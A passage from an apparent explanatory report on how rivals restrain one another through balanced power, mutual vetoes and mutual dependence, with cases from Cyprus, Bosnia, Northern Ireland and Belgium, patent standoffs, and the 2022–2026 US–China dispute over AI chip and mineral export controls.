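| 3 and 5 | 8 | 4 | 5 eliminates 3 |
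| 4 and 5 | 9 | 3 | 5 eliminates 4 |

The weaker partner in each pair would be the next victim, so it refuses to join the attack. All three rivals survive even though none has a veto or could defend itself alone against the other two. This restraint fails if the rival with a power of 4 thinks only about its first victory or trusts its partner's promise to stop there, because it will then help eliminate the weakest.

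Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin develop this argument for groups of any size in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006; journal version 2008). In their model, a coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller self-enforcing coalition within it is strong enough to eliminate the other members. Under simple majority rule, where a coalition needs more than half of the total power, a coalition of two is almost never self-enforcing, because the stronger member can get rid of the weaker. Three members can protect one another, so the economists expect military juntas of three to be more common than juntas of two.

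If the powers are 3, 4 and 10, foresight does not help. The strongest rival can defeat the other two even if they unite, so it eliminates both. If there is also a fourth rival with a power of 5, the three weaker rivals have a combined power of 12 and can eliminate the strongest. This is safe for them because, with powers of 3, 4 and 5, none of them will then join an attack on another. The strongest rival cannot win over any of them, since it could overpower any one or two partners afterwards.

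Restraint among three rivals with strengths 5, 4 and 3 can break down when their strengths change. If the strongest grows from 5 to 8, it can eliminate the others without help. If the weakest grows from 3 to 4, the two weaker rivals become equal and can eliminate the strongest without having to fear each other.

Making victory harder can also expose the weakest rival to elimination. Suppose three rivals have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and a side needs at least 60 per cent of the total power to eliminate its opponents. The 4 and the 5 have 75 per cent between them and can still remove the 3. The 5 then has only 56 per cent of what remains, too little to remove the 4. The 4 no longer has to fear being next, so it has no reason to protect the 3. This resembles the result of Diermeier and colleagues that raising the number of votes needed for a change can leave a player without defenders.

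### Dividing the loser's resources

Conquerors often keep the resources they capture, as they do in Niou and Ordeshook's theory. If three rivals have resources of 3, 4 and 5, the two strongest could divide the weakest's resources so that each ended up with 6. Neither could then defeat the other, so both might be willing to attack the weakest.

The weakest can try to prevent this by giving one unit to the strongest, which makes the powers 2, 4 and 6. The strongest then already has the 6 it could have won by fighting, and the other two together can match it but not defeat it. All three survive, although the weakest has lost a third of its resources. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose use "system stability" to mean that no state risks losing its sovereignty, and "resource stability" to mean that the distribution of wealth and power can change only because some economies grow faster than others. This example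 has only system stability, because the weakest has to give up resources to keep its independence.

Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Polish territory in 1772 partly to keep a balance among themselves, which made cooperation easier. Poland later sought protection from Prussia and signed an alliance with it in 1790. Prussia abandoned Poland when Russia invaded in 1792, and took a share of Polish territory in the second partition a year later. A concession or an alliance helps only if the stronger partner has a lasting reason to respect it. Niou and Ordeshook, in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, therefore modelled states that have no outside authority to enforce their agreements.

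The informal alliance of Pompey, Julius Caesar and Marcus Crassus, which dominated Rome from about 60 BC, may be an example of a coalition of three that failed when it became a coalition of two. Crassus died fighting the Parthians in 53 BC, and four years later Caesar and Pompey were at war. The alliance had other troubles, including the death in 54 BC of Julia, Caesar's daughter and Pompey's wife. During the crisis that led to war, the tribune Mark Antony vetoed measures against Caesar, but the Senate overrode him and he fled to Caesar's camp.

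## Mutual vetoes in divided societies

Negotiators in several divided countries have written constitutions that give vetoes to whole ethnic or linguistic communities, rather than to a single official such as Mark Antony. They hoped that a group able to block hostile laws would have less reason to fight.

### Calhoun's concurrent majority

John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and former US vice-president, set out a classic argument for mutual vetoes in *A Disquisition on Government*, reprinted in Online Library of Liberty's *Union and Liberty*. He assumed that people feel their own interests more strongly than those of others, so whoever controls a government will use it at others' expense. Under simple majority rule, the largest interest or alliance of interests takes control. Calhoun thought written limits on the majority's power would do little good, because the majority would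 also interpret those limits.

Calhoun's remedy was a "concurrent majority", which requires the consent of every major interest in society as well as of most voters. Each interest would have "a negative on the others". He expected them to compromise because otherwise the country would have no working government, and he considered anarchy "the greatest of all evils". He even cited Poland's liberum veto as support, since the Commonwealth had lasted so long with it.

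The argument works best when the default outcome is bad for everyone. A government without a budget eventually stops paying its soldiers, whichever side they support. But a group that benefits from the default can keep refusing to compromise. Calhoun wanted to protect the slaveholding South, whose population was growing more slowly than the North's. He defended slavery as "a positive good", and a Southern veto over federal laws would have helped preserve it, because slavery continued wherever no law abolished it.

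Calhoun's scheme gave no vote or veto to enslaved people, who made up more than half of South Carolina's population in 1850. Ross Lence, who edited the Online Library of Liberty collection, asks who would decide which groups deserved a veto and what would protect a minority within each state. The Confederate constitution later embodied Calhoun's theories, according to Infoplease's *Calhoun, John Caldwell*.

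For most of the years between 1820 and 1850, the South had an informal veto because there were as many slave states as free states, so each section could block the other in the Senate. California's admission as a free state in 1850 ended this balance, and eleven Southern states seceded in 1860 and 1861. The loss of the veto was only one of many causes of secession, but the arrangement could not have lasted unless new slave states kept joining the Union.

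### Lijphart and his critics

The political scientist Arend Lijphart developed a modern version of the argument from his study of the Netherlands. Dutch Catholics, Calvinists, socialists and liberals had their own schools, newspapers and hospitals, but their leaders governed together. Lijphart called this system consociational democracy. It combines a coalition of all the main groups, proportional shares of public posts, self-government for each group in its own affairs, and a mutual veto as a last resort.

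Lijphart argued in 1977 that minorities would seldom use their vetoes, for three reasons (quoted in McCulloch, 2017, *The Use and Abuse of Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Systems*). A group that vetoes too often invites the others to veto in return. Having a veto also gives a group a sense of security that "makes the actual use of it improbable". Finally, every group can see that unrestrained vetoes would bring government to a halt.

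Security matters most after a war, when groups share a government with rivals who were recently shooting at them. In *Minority Vetoes in Consociational Legislatures*, Haymond suggests that a minority veto could help these groups trust that government.

Donald Horowitz, a political scientist and one of Lijphart's main critics, thinks such coalitions encourage competition within each group. If a leader compromises with another community, rivals in his own can accuse him of betrayal, and he can publicly prove his loyalty by using a veto. Horowitz prefers electoral rules that reward politicians for winning votes from other groups. McCulloch also reports Philip Roeder and Donald Rothchild's warning that power-sharing encourages brinkmanship, as each side tries to extract concessions from the other, much like in the hold-up problem.

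Critics also say that vetoes for named groups freeze the divisions that caused the conflict. Bosnia's constitution gives vetoes to Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs, but not to Jews, Roma or people who reject ethnic labels. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that excluding such people from the presidency and the upper house of parliament was discriminatory. Bosnia had still not changed the rules fifteen years later.

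Northern Ireland supplies evidence for both sides. In 2003, after five years of power-sharing and suspensions, voters made the more uncompromising party in each community the larger one, as Horowitz would have expected. But those parties, the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) and Sinn Féin, formed a government together in 2007.

### Cyprus, 1960–1963

When Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960, about four fifths of its people were Greek Cypriots and just under a fifth were Turkish Cypriots. Under the new constitution, the Greek Cypriot president and the Turkish Cypriot vice-president could each veto decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security. Laws on taxes, elections and municipalities needed separate majorities of the Greek and Turkish members of parliament. Eight of the 15 Turkish Cypriot members could therefore block a tax that all 35 Greek Cypriot members supported.

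The vice-president, Fazıl Küçük, apparently used his veto only once. In October 1961 he rejected a plan for an army with mixed units because he wanted the two communities to serve in separate units. Cyprus did not get the army its constitution called for, but both communities built up irregular forces that nobody could veto.

The requirement for separate majorities on taxes caused more trouble. The tax laws left over from British rule were about to expire, so the Turkish Cypriot members could end the government's legal authority to collect revenue by refusing to renew them. They did so in 1961, partly to press for the 30 per cent of civil service posts that the constitution had promised their community. A veto over an expiring law resembles the Iran snapback because the party that wants to keep the existing arrangement needs the other's consent.

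The constitution set up a constitutional court to settle disputes between the two sides, with one Greek Cypriot judge, one Turkish Cypriot judge and a neutral president from abroad. In April 1963 the court struck down measures that each side had taken on municipalities. The government had already said it would not respect such a ruling, and the court's German president resigned soon afterwards.

In November 1963 President Makarios proposed thirteen changes to the constitution, beginning with the abolition of both vetoes. Fighting broke out in December. Turkish Cypriots left the government or were driven out, depending on the account, and Greek Cypriots have run the state without them ever since. The vice-president's veto is still in the constitution, but the office is vacant.

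Cyprus has been divided since 1974, when Turkey invaded after a coup backed by the Greek military government. A 2004 UN plan to reunite the island would have given both communities vetoes again. Turkish Cypriots approved the plan in a referendum, but 76 per cent of Greek Cypriot voters rejected it.

*Safeguarding Democracy* (Graham, Miller and Strøm, 2017) cites Cyprus as an example of the rigidity that results from including many opposed interests in a government. But the Cypriot constitution had little support to begin with. Greece, Turkey and Britain had negotiated its main terms, while many Greek Cypriots wanted union with Greece and many Turkish Cypriots wanted partition.

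### Bosnia's two vetoes

The Dayton Agreement, which ended the Bosnian war in 1995, left the country with a weak central state and two largely self-governing "entities". Most people in Republika Srpska are Serbs, and most in the Federation are Bosniaks or Croats. Two thirds of either entity's members in the lower house of the state parliament can block any decision without giving a reason. For Republika Srpska, this means ten of the house's 42 members.

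The second veto protects the "vital interests" of Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. Each people has five delegates in the upper house, and three of the five can declare that a proposal threatens their people's vital interest. If delegates from another people object, a committee has five days to settle the matter before it goes to the Constitutional Court.

Politicians have used the entity veto far more often than the vital-interest veto. The constitutional lawyer Kasim Trnka and his colleagues found that it accounted for more than half of the state parliament's rejections of bills between 1997 and 2007. According to McCulloch, the Constitutional Court ruled on only nine vital-interest disputes between 1996 and 2013 and upheld the claim in four of them. She suggests that the need to justify a vital-interest claim may explain part of the difference. A party that can use the entity veto also has little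 reason to risk losing in court.

When the parliament rejects a bill, the existing law stays in force, but in the early years there was often none. Bosnia began without an agreed flag or a common vehicle number plate. In December 1997, the High Representative, an international official who oversees the civilian side of the peace agreement, gained the power to impose laws and dismiss officials. He chose a flag two months later. Since then, High Representatives have made more than 900 such decisions.

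In *Vetoes, deadlock and deliberative umpiring*, Levy and O'Flynn (2024) note serious questions about whom the High Representative answers to and how much the office has helped to reconcile the communities. Such an umpire can pass laws that parties have blocked, but it may also weaken their incentive to compromise. A politician who expects the High Representative to impose a necessary but unpopular law can vote against it without consequence.

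Resistance to the High Representative continues. In 2021 Bosnian Serb politicians boycotted state institutions after he banned genocide denial. In February 2025 a Bosnian court convicted Milorad Dodik, then president of Republika Srpska, of defying the High Representative's decisions. Dodik lost his appeal that August and was stripped of his office.

### Northern Ireland's petition of concern

The 1998 Good Friday Agreement ended most of the violence between unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want it to join the Republic of Ireland. Any 30 of the 108 members of the new Assembly could sign a "petition of concern" against a proposal on any subject, from flags to planning law. The proposal then needed substantial support from both unionists and nationalists as well as an overall majority.

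McCulloch counts seven petitions before the Assembly's long suspension from 2002 to 2007, 33 between 2007 and 2011, and 118 between 2011 and 2016. The last figure overstates the increase, because members could petition against each amendment to a bill separately. The DUP signed 46 petitions on amendments to a single welfare bill. Counted by subject, the number rose only from 21 to 33 between the last two periods.

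Even so, the DUP could use the procedure freely after 2007 because it was the only party with 30 or more seats and did not need another party's signatures. It co-sponsored one petition in the Assembly's first period and signed more than 70 between 2011 and 2016.

McCulloch classifies about 70 per cent of the subjects from 2011 to 2016 as the kind of vital interests that stricter constitutions protect, such as language and education. Another 12 per cent concerned equality issues that were not specifically ethnic, such as same-sex marriage. The remaining 18 per cent looked partisan, including petitions that shielded members from investigation. She had to use judgment in classifying them because parties rarely explained which interest was at stake.

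The Assembly continued to pass laws despite the veto. Christopher McCrudden and colleagues, whom McCulloch cites, found that the Scottish Parliament, which has wider powers and no such veto, passed only eight more laws over the same period. But this count excludes proposals that members dropped because they expected a petition.

A blocked proposal left the existing law in place, so the parties that opposed same-sex marriage needed only to keep blocking it. In November 2015 a motion in favour won by 53 votes to 52 but failed because of a petition. The UK Parliament changed the law in 2019, while the Assembly was not sitting. Parliament had earlier taken over the disputed welfare reforms too, with the Assembly's consent.

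Petitions became harder to use after 2017. The Assembly shrank to 90 members at that year's election but kept the 30-signature rule, and the DUP won 28 seats, too few to file a petition alone. In January 2020 the parties agreed to use petitions only as a last resort, to state their reasons and to allow 14 days for further consideration. A 2022 law also requires signatures from at least two parties. Levy and O'Flynn counted 159 petitions by December 2024, with none since the 2020 agreement.

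This fall is weaker evidence for the reforms than it looks, because the Assembly did not function for about two of those five years. The first minister and deputy first minister, one from each community, can hold office only together, so either of their parties can bring down the government by withdrawing. Sinn Féin did so in January 2017, and the DUP did so in February 2022 to demand changes to post-Brexit trade rules. The DUP returned two years later, after the British government offered some changes.

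The DUP could no longer block individual laws by itself, but it could still block the whole government by walking out. The walkout was hold-up on a large scale, because the party was objecting to trade rules that the Assembly did not control.

### Belgium's alarm bell

Belgium's Dutch speakers outnumber its French speakers by about three to two. Under the "alarm-bell" procedure, introduced in 1970, three quarters of either language group in a house of parliament can declare that a bill would gravely damage relations between the communities. Parliament then suspends the bill and sends it to the cabinet, which has equal numbers of Dutch-speaking and French-speaking ministers. The cabinet has 30 days to give its opinion, after which parliament can vote on the bill. The procedure does not apply to budgets.

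According to McCulloch, French speakers have used it twice, and there seems to have been no third case since she wrote. The first case, in 1985, concerned a university institution in Dutch-speaking Limburg. In 2010 French speakers used it to try to stop the division of a bilingual electoral district around Brussels. The government had already resigned over the dispute, and an election followed within weeks. The parties then took 541 days to form a new government, which divided the district as part of a wider settlement.

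The alarm bell only delays a bill, so its rare use is weak evidence of how often groups would use a real veto. French speakers have stronger protection from other rules. They hold half the cabinet posts, and laws that change the powers of the regions and communities need a majority in each language group. Belgium has also moved education, culture and other contentious matters to regional and community governments, which leaves fewer federal bills to fight over.

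As in Northern Ireland, the most damaging deadlocks occur over forming a government. The Brussels region's government needs the support of a majority in each language group. The region held an election in June 2024 and still had no new government 541 days later.

### Comparing the four countries

| | What groups could block | Recorded use | What happened without agreement | How deadlocks ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
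| Cyprus, 1960–1963 | Foreign and defence decisions, taxes, electoral and municipal laws | One vice-presidential veto, besides blocked tax laws | Expiring laws lapsed | Fighting, after which one side governed alone |
| Bosnia | Any decision of the state parliament | Entity veto: over half of rejected bills, 1997–2007. Vital-interest veto: nine court rulings by 2013 | Existing law stayed, if there was one | The High Representative imposed laws |
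| Northern Ireland | Almost any Assembly proposal | 159 petitions by December 2024 | Existing law stayed | Negotiation, or legislation in London |
| Belgium | Most ordinary federal bills, but only temporarily | Two alarm bells | The bill could go ahead | Negotiation between parties |

The number of vetoes cast is a poor guide to stability. Power-sharing collapsed in Cyprus after one vice-presidential veto, while Northern Ireland avoided a return to large-scale violence despite 159 petitions. A group may not use its veto because it feels secure, as Lijphart hoped, because the majority no longer proposes anything the group would reject, or because it fears what the majority would do if it objected.

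What happened when a bill failed explains more of the difference between these cases. In Belfast, a failed bill usually left existing law in place, whereas a failed tax bill in Nicosia threatened the government's income. Outside help also mattered. London could legislate for Northern Ireland, and the High Representative could do so in Bosnia, where foreign troops also kept the peace. In Cyprus, two of the constitution's outside guarantors, Greece and Turkey, each supported one side.

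Northern Ireland does not fit well with Lijphart's expectation that groups would use their vetoes sparingly for fear of retaliation. The DUP could start petitions of concern alone, while its rivals had to find allies, so the DUP had less reason to fear retaliation in kind.

### What cross-country studies measure

Four countries are too few to establish whether vetoes generally help to keep the peace. In a 2003 study, Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie examined 38 civil wars that ended in negotiated settlements between 1945 and 1998. Graham and colleagues note that all but one of these settlements included some form of power-sharing, so Hartzell and Hoddie could hardly compare settlements with and without it. They instead counted how many kinds of power (political, military, territorial and economic) each settlement divided. Peace was more likely to last where settlements divided more of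 them. This result concerns whole packages of guarantees, so it does not isolate the effect of a veto.

Graham and colleagues used a larger dataset covering 180 countries from 1975 to 2010. It records 19 institutions, which they group into three types.

- Inclusive arrangements guarantee groups a share in central decisions. They comprise mutual vetoes, compulsory coalitions, reserved government posts, reserved seats in parliament and rules for including all groups in the army.
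- Dispersive arrangements give powers to regions, for example over taxes, schools and police.
- Constraining arrangements limit what any government may do, through independent courts, religious freedom and restrictions on the military's role in politics.

The researchers then examined whether each democracy survived the following five years. On average, 95.1 per cent did. An increase of one standard deviation in constraining arrangements raised this to 97.5 per cent, which roughly halves the risk of breakdown. Inclusive and dispersive arrangements had no statistically significant effect across all democracies.

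The results were different in democracies that had emerged from civil war within the past ten years. Moving from a low level of inclusive arrangements (the 10th percentile) to a high one (the 90th) raised the chance of survival by 8.3 per cent. The same increase in constraining arrangements raised the chance by 20.9 per cent, while the same increase in dispersive arrangements lowered it by 19.7 per cent. Only two post-war democracies with above-average inclusion broke down, Lebanon in 1976 and Pakistan in 1999. But the post-war sample contained just 31 periods of democracy, so a few more failures could have changed the estimates considerably.

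Inclusive arrangements protected democracies against leaders who seized extra power, but not against military coups or renewed civil war. This makes sense because a veto only blocks actions that need the holder's consent. A minister can use one to block a colleague's decree, but a general can attempt a coup without the minister's consent.

Gates, Graham and colleagues (2016), in *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace*, applied the same three types to the outbreak and recurrence of civil war. Only constraining arrangements reduced the risk. They argue that this is because inclusive arrangements mainly protect political leaders, whereas civil liberties and independent courts also protect the ordinary people whom rebel leaders would need to recruit.

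A court that can strike down laws also has blocking power, but it is supposed to be independent of the rivals. However, Graham and colleagues found that legislative checks on the executive had no clear effect on democratic survival, so adding veto players of the kind Tsebelis counts may not make a democracy safer.

These studies mostly measure the rules written in constitutions. Graham and colleagues list Cyprus from 1975 to 2010 as an example of highly inclusive power-sharing, although no Turkish Cypriot had held the vice-president's veto since the 1960s. They argue that unenforced rules should make real effects harder to detect. That is true on average, but in a case like Cyprus, the veto can also be credited with stability it did not produce.

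*Power Sharing* (Bormann, Cederman and colleagues, 2019) compared formal rules with how ethnic groups actually share power. According to a published summary of the work, formal rules promote peace mainly by changing how groups behave.

### Why vetoes appear where war is likely

In *Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint*, Strøm, Gates and colleagues (2017) found that inclusive arrangements are common in countries that have recently had a conflict, while constraining ones are comparatively rare there. Because countries do not adopt vetoes at random, vetoes can look harmful even if they help.

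Suppose 100 countries have a 40 per cent risk of civil war and another 100 have an 8 per cent risk. A veto would cut the risk by a quarter, to 30 per cent in the first group and 6 per cent in the second. If 80 of the high-risk countries and 10 of the low-risk ones adopt vetoes, about 27 per cent of the countries with vetoes will have a war, compared with 14 per cent of those without. Someone who compared these rates without accounting for the countries' initial risk would wrongly conclude that vetoes double the risk of war.

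Selection effects can also make mutual vetoes look more effective than they are. In *Mutual veto and power-sharing*, Ram and Strøm (2014) found that mutual vetoes are rare and occur mostly in diverse societies that are more developed than the world average. Such countries might well have stayed peaceful without them. Ram and Strøm argue that, to work, a mutual veto must be enforceable, include every group that could wreck the settlement, and suit the interests of the groups it covers. Poor countries recovering from war often lack the courts and officials to enforce one, and a dominant coalition may punish a minority for using it. In the model at the beginning of this report, this punishment raises c, the cost of blocking, until the veto is no longer credible.

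Graham and colleagues tried to deal with selection by measuring institutions five years before the outcome and controlling for income, ethnic diversity and past breakdowns. They also used features of a country's colonial past to predict its institutions. They predicted inclusive arrangements from the former colonial power's own level of inclusion and its use of proportional representation. Their main results held up, but the method is valid only if colonial rule affected a democracy's survival solely through these institutions and the other factors they controlled for. That is doubtful, because colonial rule also shaped borders, armies and relations between ethnic groups.

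Wucherpfennig's *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* models power-sharing as a strategic choice by governments facing a threat of war. A government may offer a dangerous group a share of power and exclude a weak one. If so, power-sharing depends partly on a group's ability to fight, and a government may withdraw the offer once that ability declines.

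## Blocking by withholding supplies

A supplier's blocking power lasts only until customers find another source, so it can fade much as a minority's share of government can. When two rivals each control something the other needs, each can answer a refusal to deliver in kind, so both hold back from the blocking itself.

### Hostages in exchange

A hostage secures a promise only while he is held. In 1360 England released the captured French king, John II, in return for a promised ransom, and took two of his sons among the hostages. One of them, Louis of Anjou, escaped in 1363. John went back to London, where he died in 1364.

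In *Credible Commitments*, the economist Oliver Williamson (1983) applies the idea to trade. He distinguishes credible commitments, which both parties make to safeguard their relationship, from credible threats, which one party makes to gain an advantage. Both appear mainly where someone has made an irreversible, specialised investment. Suppose a supplier builds a factory for a part that only one carmaker uses. The carmaker can then demand a lower price, since the supplier has no other buyer. But if the carmaker has also bought machinery that works only with that part, it too loses heavily when the deal collapses.

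A good hostage is valuable to the party that gives it but of little use to the holder, who might otherwise prefer to keep it. One weakness of hostages is that harming them does not undo a betrayal. A supplier loses sales if it retaliates by refusing to deliver, so its rival may doubt that it will.

A hypothetical example includes this doubt. Rivals A and B supply each other, and each one's exposure is the loss it would suffer if the other stopped. Suppose that withholding gains a party 40 per cent of the damage it does, after allowing for its own lost sales, and that the victim retaliates with a probability of 60 per cent. A party then keeps supplying if

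0.6 × its own exposure > 0.4 × its rival's exposure,

which means that its own exposure must be more than two thirds of its rival's.

| A's exposure | B's exposure | A's gain from withholding | A's expected loss | A's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 6 | Keep supplying |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | 3.6 | Withhold |
| 6 | 6 | 2.4 | 3.6 | Keep supplying |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 | Withhold |

When rivals can withhold supplies from each other, restraint depends on how evenly they rely on those supplies rather than how heavily. If both find substitutes at the same pace, neither has a reason to withhold. But each would like to become less dependent while the other stays dependent, and restraint ends if one gets far enough ahead.

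### Patent standoffs

A patent owner can ask a court to stop others from selling products that use its invention. In January 1986 a court order forced Kodak out of the instant-camera business for infringing Polaroid's patents, and Kodak later paid Polaroid more than $900 million. Manufacturers with expensive factories had reason to fear similar court orders and payments.

Hall and Ziedonis (2001), in *The patent paradox revisited*, interviewed people in the US semiconductor industry and analysed the patents of 95 firms from 1979 to 1995. Surveys had suggested that these firms did not rely heavily on patents to profit from their research, yet they had patented far more since the mid-1980s. The results suggest that stronger US patent rights set off "patent portfolio races" among firms with large capital investments. In the table's terms, owning a chip factory increases a firm's exposure, while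 holding a portfolio of patents increases the exposure of anyone who might sue it. The findings explain why firms accumulated patents, but they do not show that the resulting standoffs prevented lawsuits.

The smartphone industry gives mixed evidence on whether rivals who can block each other show restraint. Apple and Motorola began suing each other in 2010. Google bought Motorola's phone business in 2012 for $12.5 billion, partly for its roughly 17,000 patents. In May 2014 Apple and Google dropped all their direct lawsuits against each other, about 20 in the United States and Germany.

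The two companies may have settled because neither had much power to block the other's products, and not mainly because they feared each other's patents. A US judge had dismissed one of the principal cases in 2012 because neither side could prove its damages, although an appeals court revived it shortly before the settlement. American courts had also become less willing to order products off the market after a Supreme Court ruling in 2006.

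Apple and Google did not license their patents to each other, so either could sue again. Under a cross-licence, each firm gives up its power to block the other for as long as the licence lasts. Apple signed a ten-year cross-licence with the phone maker HTC in 2012.

Apple and Samsung, rival phone makers, fought in court from 2011 to 2018 even though Apple bought many of its components from Samsung. Neither cut off that trade. Their dependence on each other may have limited the dispute, but it did not prevent it.

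A firm that sells no products, like A in the table's last row, has no sales for a countersuit to stop. NTP, a company that owned patents on wireless email but made no devices, sued Research In Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry. A court order could have shut down much of the BlackBerry service in the United States, and Research In Motion's own patents were useless against NTP. Research In Motion paid $612.5 million in March 2006 to end the case, even though the US patent office had already moved to reject NTP's patents.

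Manufacturers can use such firms to attack rivals without exposing themselves directly to retaliation. In 2011 Apple, Microsoft and several partners bought the patents of Nortel, a bankrupt Canadian company, for $4.5 billion. Many of the patents went to Rockstar, a company that the buyers owned and that sold no products. Rockstar sued Google and several makers of Android phones in 2013, and settled with Google a year later. Google could still have retaliated against Rockstar's owners.

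### Supply networks as weapons

States can also use trade to coerce one another, and often one side is much more exposed than the other. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that businesses prefer to join networks that many others already use, so money, data and goods increasingly flow through a few hubs, most of them in rich countries and especially in the United States. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, by contrast, expected global networks to make countries dependent on one another and the inequalities between them to diminish with time.

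A state with authority over a network hub can learn from what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", or shut others out, which they call the "chokepoint effect". The state also needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. The United States and its European allies together were able to cut banks off from SWIFT, the service that carries payment messages between banks. On the internet, the United States could collect information from American companies but lacked the institutions to make them exclude other countries. Oil is harder to use this way because it has many sellers and no single point of control.

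Farrell and Newman also explain why such power may not last. States stay in a network while they gain more than they lose from it, and each use of a chokepoint increases the harm they expect from staying. In 2018 the United States temporarily banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and ZTE stopped most of its operations within weeks. The ban seems to have led the Chinese government to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. Schelling's remark that the power to hurt works best in reserve applies especially to withholding supplies, because the victim learns to do without the supplier.

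The United States and China have an unusual relationship because each controls a chokepoint. American companies design most of the best AI chips, and manufacturers in other countries use American technology to make them. China mines or refines most of the world's supply of several minerals used in chips, magnets and weapons.

### Chips and minerals, 2022–2025

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It tightened the rules in October 2023 and again on 2 December 2024. The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. VOA (2026) reports that the ban was widely seen as retaliation.

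The U.S. chip controls are a form of denial, because they are meant to keep China from training the most capable AI systems whether or not it changes its policies. China's mineral ban is a form of punishment, since withholding gallium does not give China any chips and helps it only if the damage persuades Washington to relent or to stop adding controls.

In April 2025, after President Donald Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China required licences for exports of seven rare earth elements, which manufacturers use in magnets for cars and missiles. Some American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 per cent. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May because the company lacked magnets. In June, China agreed to speed up its licences, and the United States agreed to lift several new restrictions, including one on chip-design software.

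That arrangement lasted about three months. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. On 9 October China announced much wider rare earth controls, which would have applied to some goods made abroad with Chinese materials. It also added controls on certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

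Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce. China paused the October controls and the December 2024 ban for about a year. The United States paused its new ownership rule and cut some tariffs, but kept its main chip controls. *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the mineral controls as a powerful source of leverage that helped make Washington back down. They worked against tariffs and the newest restrictions, but much less well against the older chip controls.

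### The truce in 2026

The truce covered particular measures, and both governments kept adding others. In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission put "advanced robotic devices" on a list of equipment it considers a security risk. On 5 August China barred its companies from dealing with seven American companies and organisations and tightened export controls on drones bound for the United States. *Beijing launches its broadest trade retaliation since Busan truce* (2026) cites the bank BNP Paribas's view that these steps are the start of a Chinese version of Washington's own methods. China's commerce ministry called the steps "generally restrained", according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026).

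In September the two governments extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. They also agreed on a channel to discuss AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. On 9 November China extended its pause on the October 2025 controls to the same date.

A week later, the United States closed a gap in its chip controls. Until then, Chinese companies that could not import the chips could rent them in foreign data centres. Under the new rule, which took effect on 19 November, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

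The rule applies to chips already installed if a data centre later starts renting them out in this way, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients with US headquarters if they report monthly. The law firm Katten stresses in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that this is a licensing requirement, not a ban. Data centres must find out who ultimately owns their customers, so the rule may also give Washington the kind of information that Farrell and Newman associate with control of a hub.

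China's commerce ministry said on 17 November that the rule departed from the two leaders' "important consensus" and threatened countermeasures, as quoted in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that week but reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Even so, on 24 November China extended the suspension of its mineral ban to 27 January 2027.

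| Measure | Introduced | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US licences for advanced AI chips | October 2022 | In force, and wider since 19 November 2026 |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Stricter Chinese reviews of graphite exports to the US | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
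| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to US military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Wider Chinese controls on rare earths, diamonds and battery technology | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

American buyers of gallium and the other minerals still need ordinary Chinese export licences. China can therefore reduce supplies by approving licences slowly, without formally breaking the truce. Sky News Arabia (2026) reports that the US government complains that China has not eased rare earth supplies as it promised.

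### How substitutes reduce each side's leverage

The November rule shows how much China had come to rely on ways around the chip controls. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. Strict enforcement could therefore threaten up to about two fifths of the expected total. A government could also deprive its rival of chips by attacking chip factories, but that would be sabotage, not a refusal to sell.

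China's other substitute is its own chips. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese producer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its main model in 2026. These chips are less powerful than Nvidia's best, and Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Beijing still seems willing to accept worse chips for a time to build up its own industry. In September 2025, Chinese regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

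The American position varies by mineral. China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony in 2025, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited by The Straits Times. China has less leverage than these shares suggest over materials that buyers need only in small amounts. The United States uses about 20 tonnes of gallium a year, excluding the gallium in imported finished parts, so several years' supply would fit into a few lorries. In February 2026 the US government announced a stockpile of critical minerals with nearly $12 billion in funding.

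Minerals can also reach the United States through other countries, just as chips reach China. Between December 2024 and April 2025, while the Chinese ban was in force, the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, more than in the previous three years combined.

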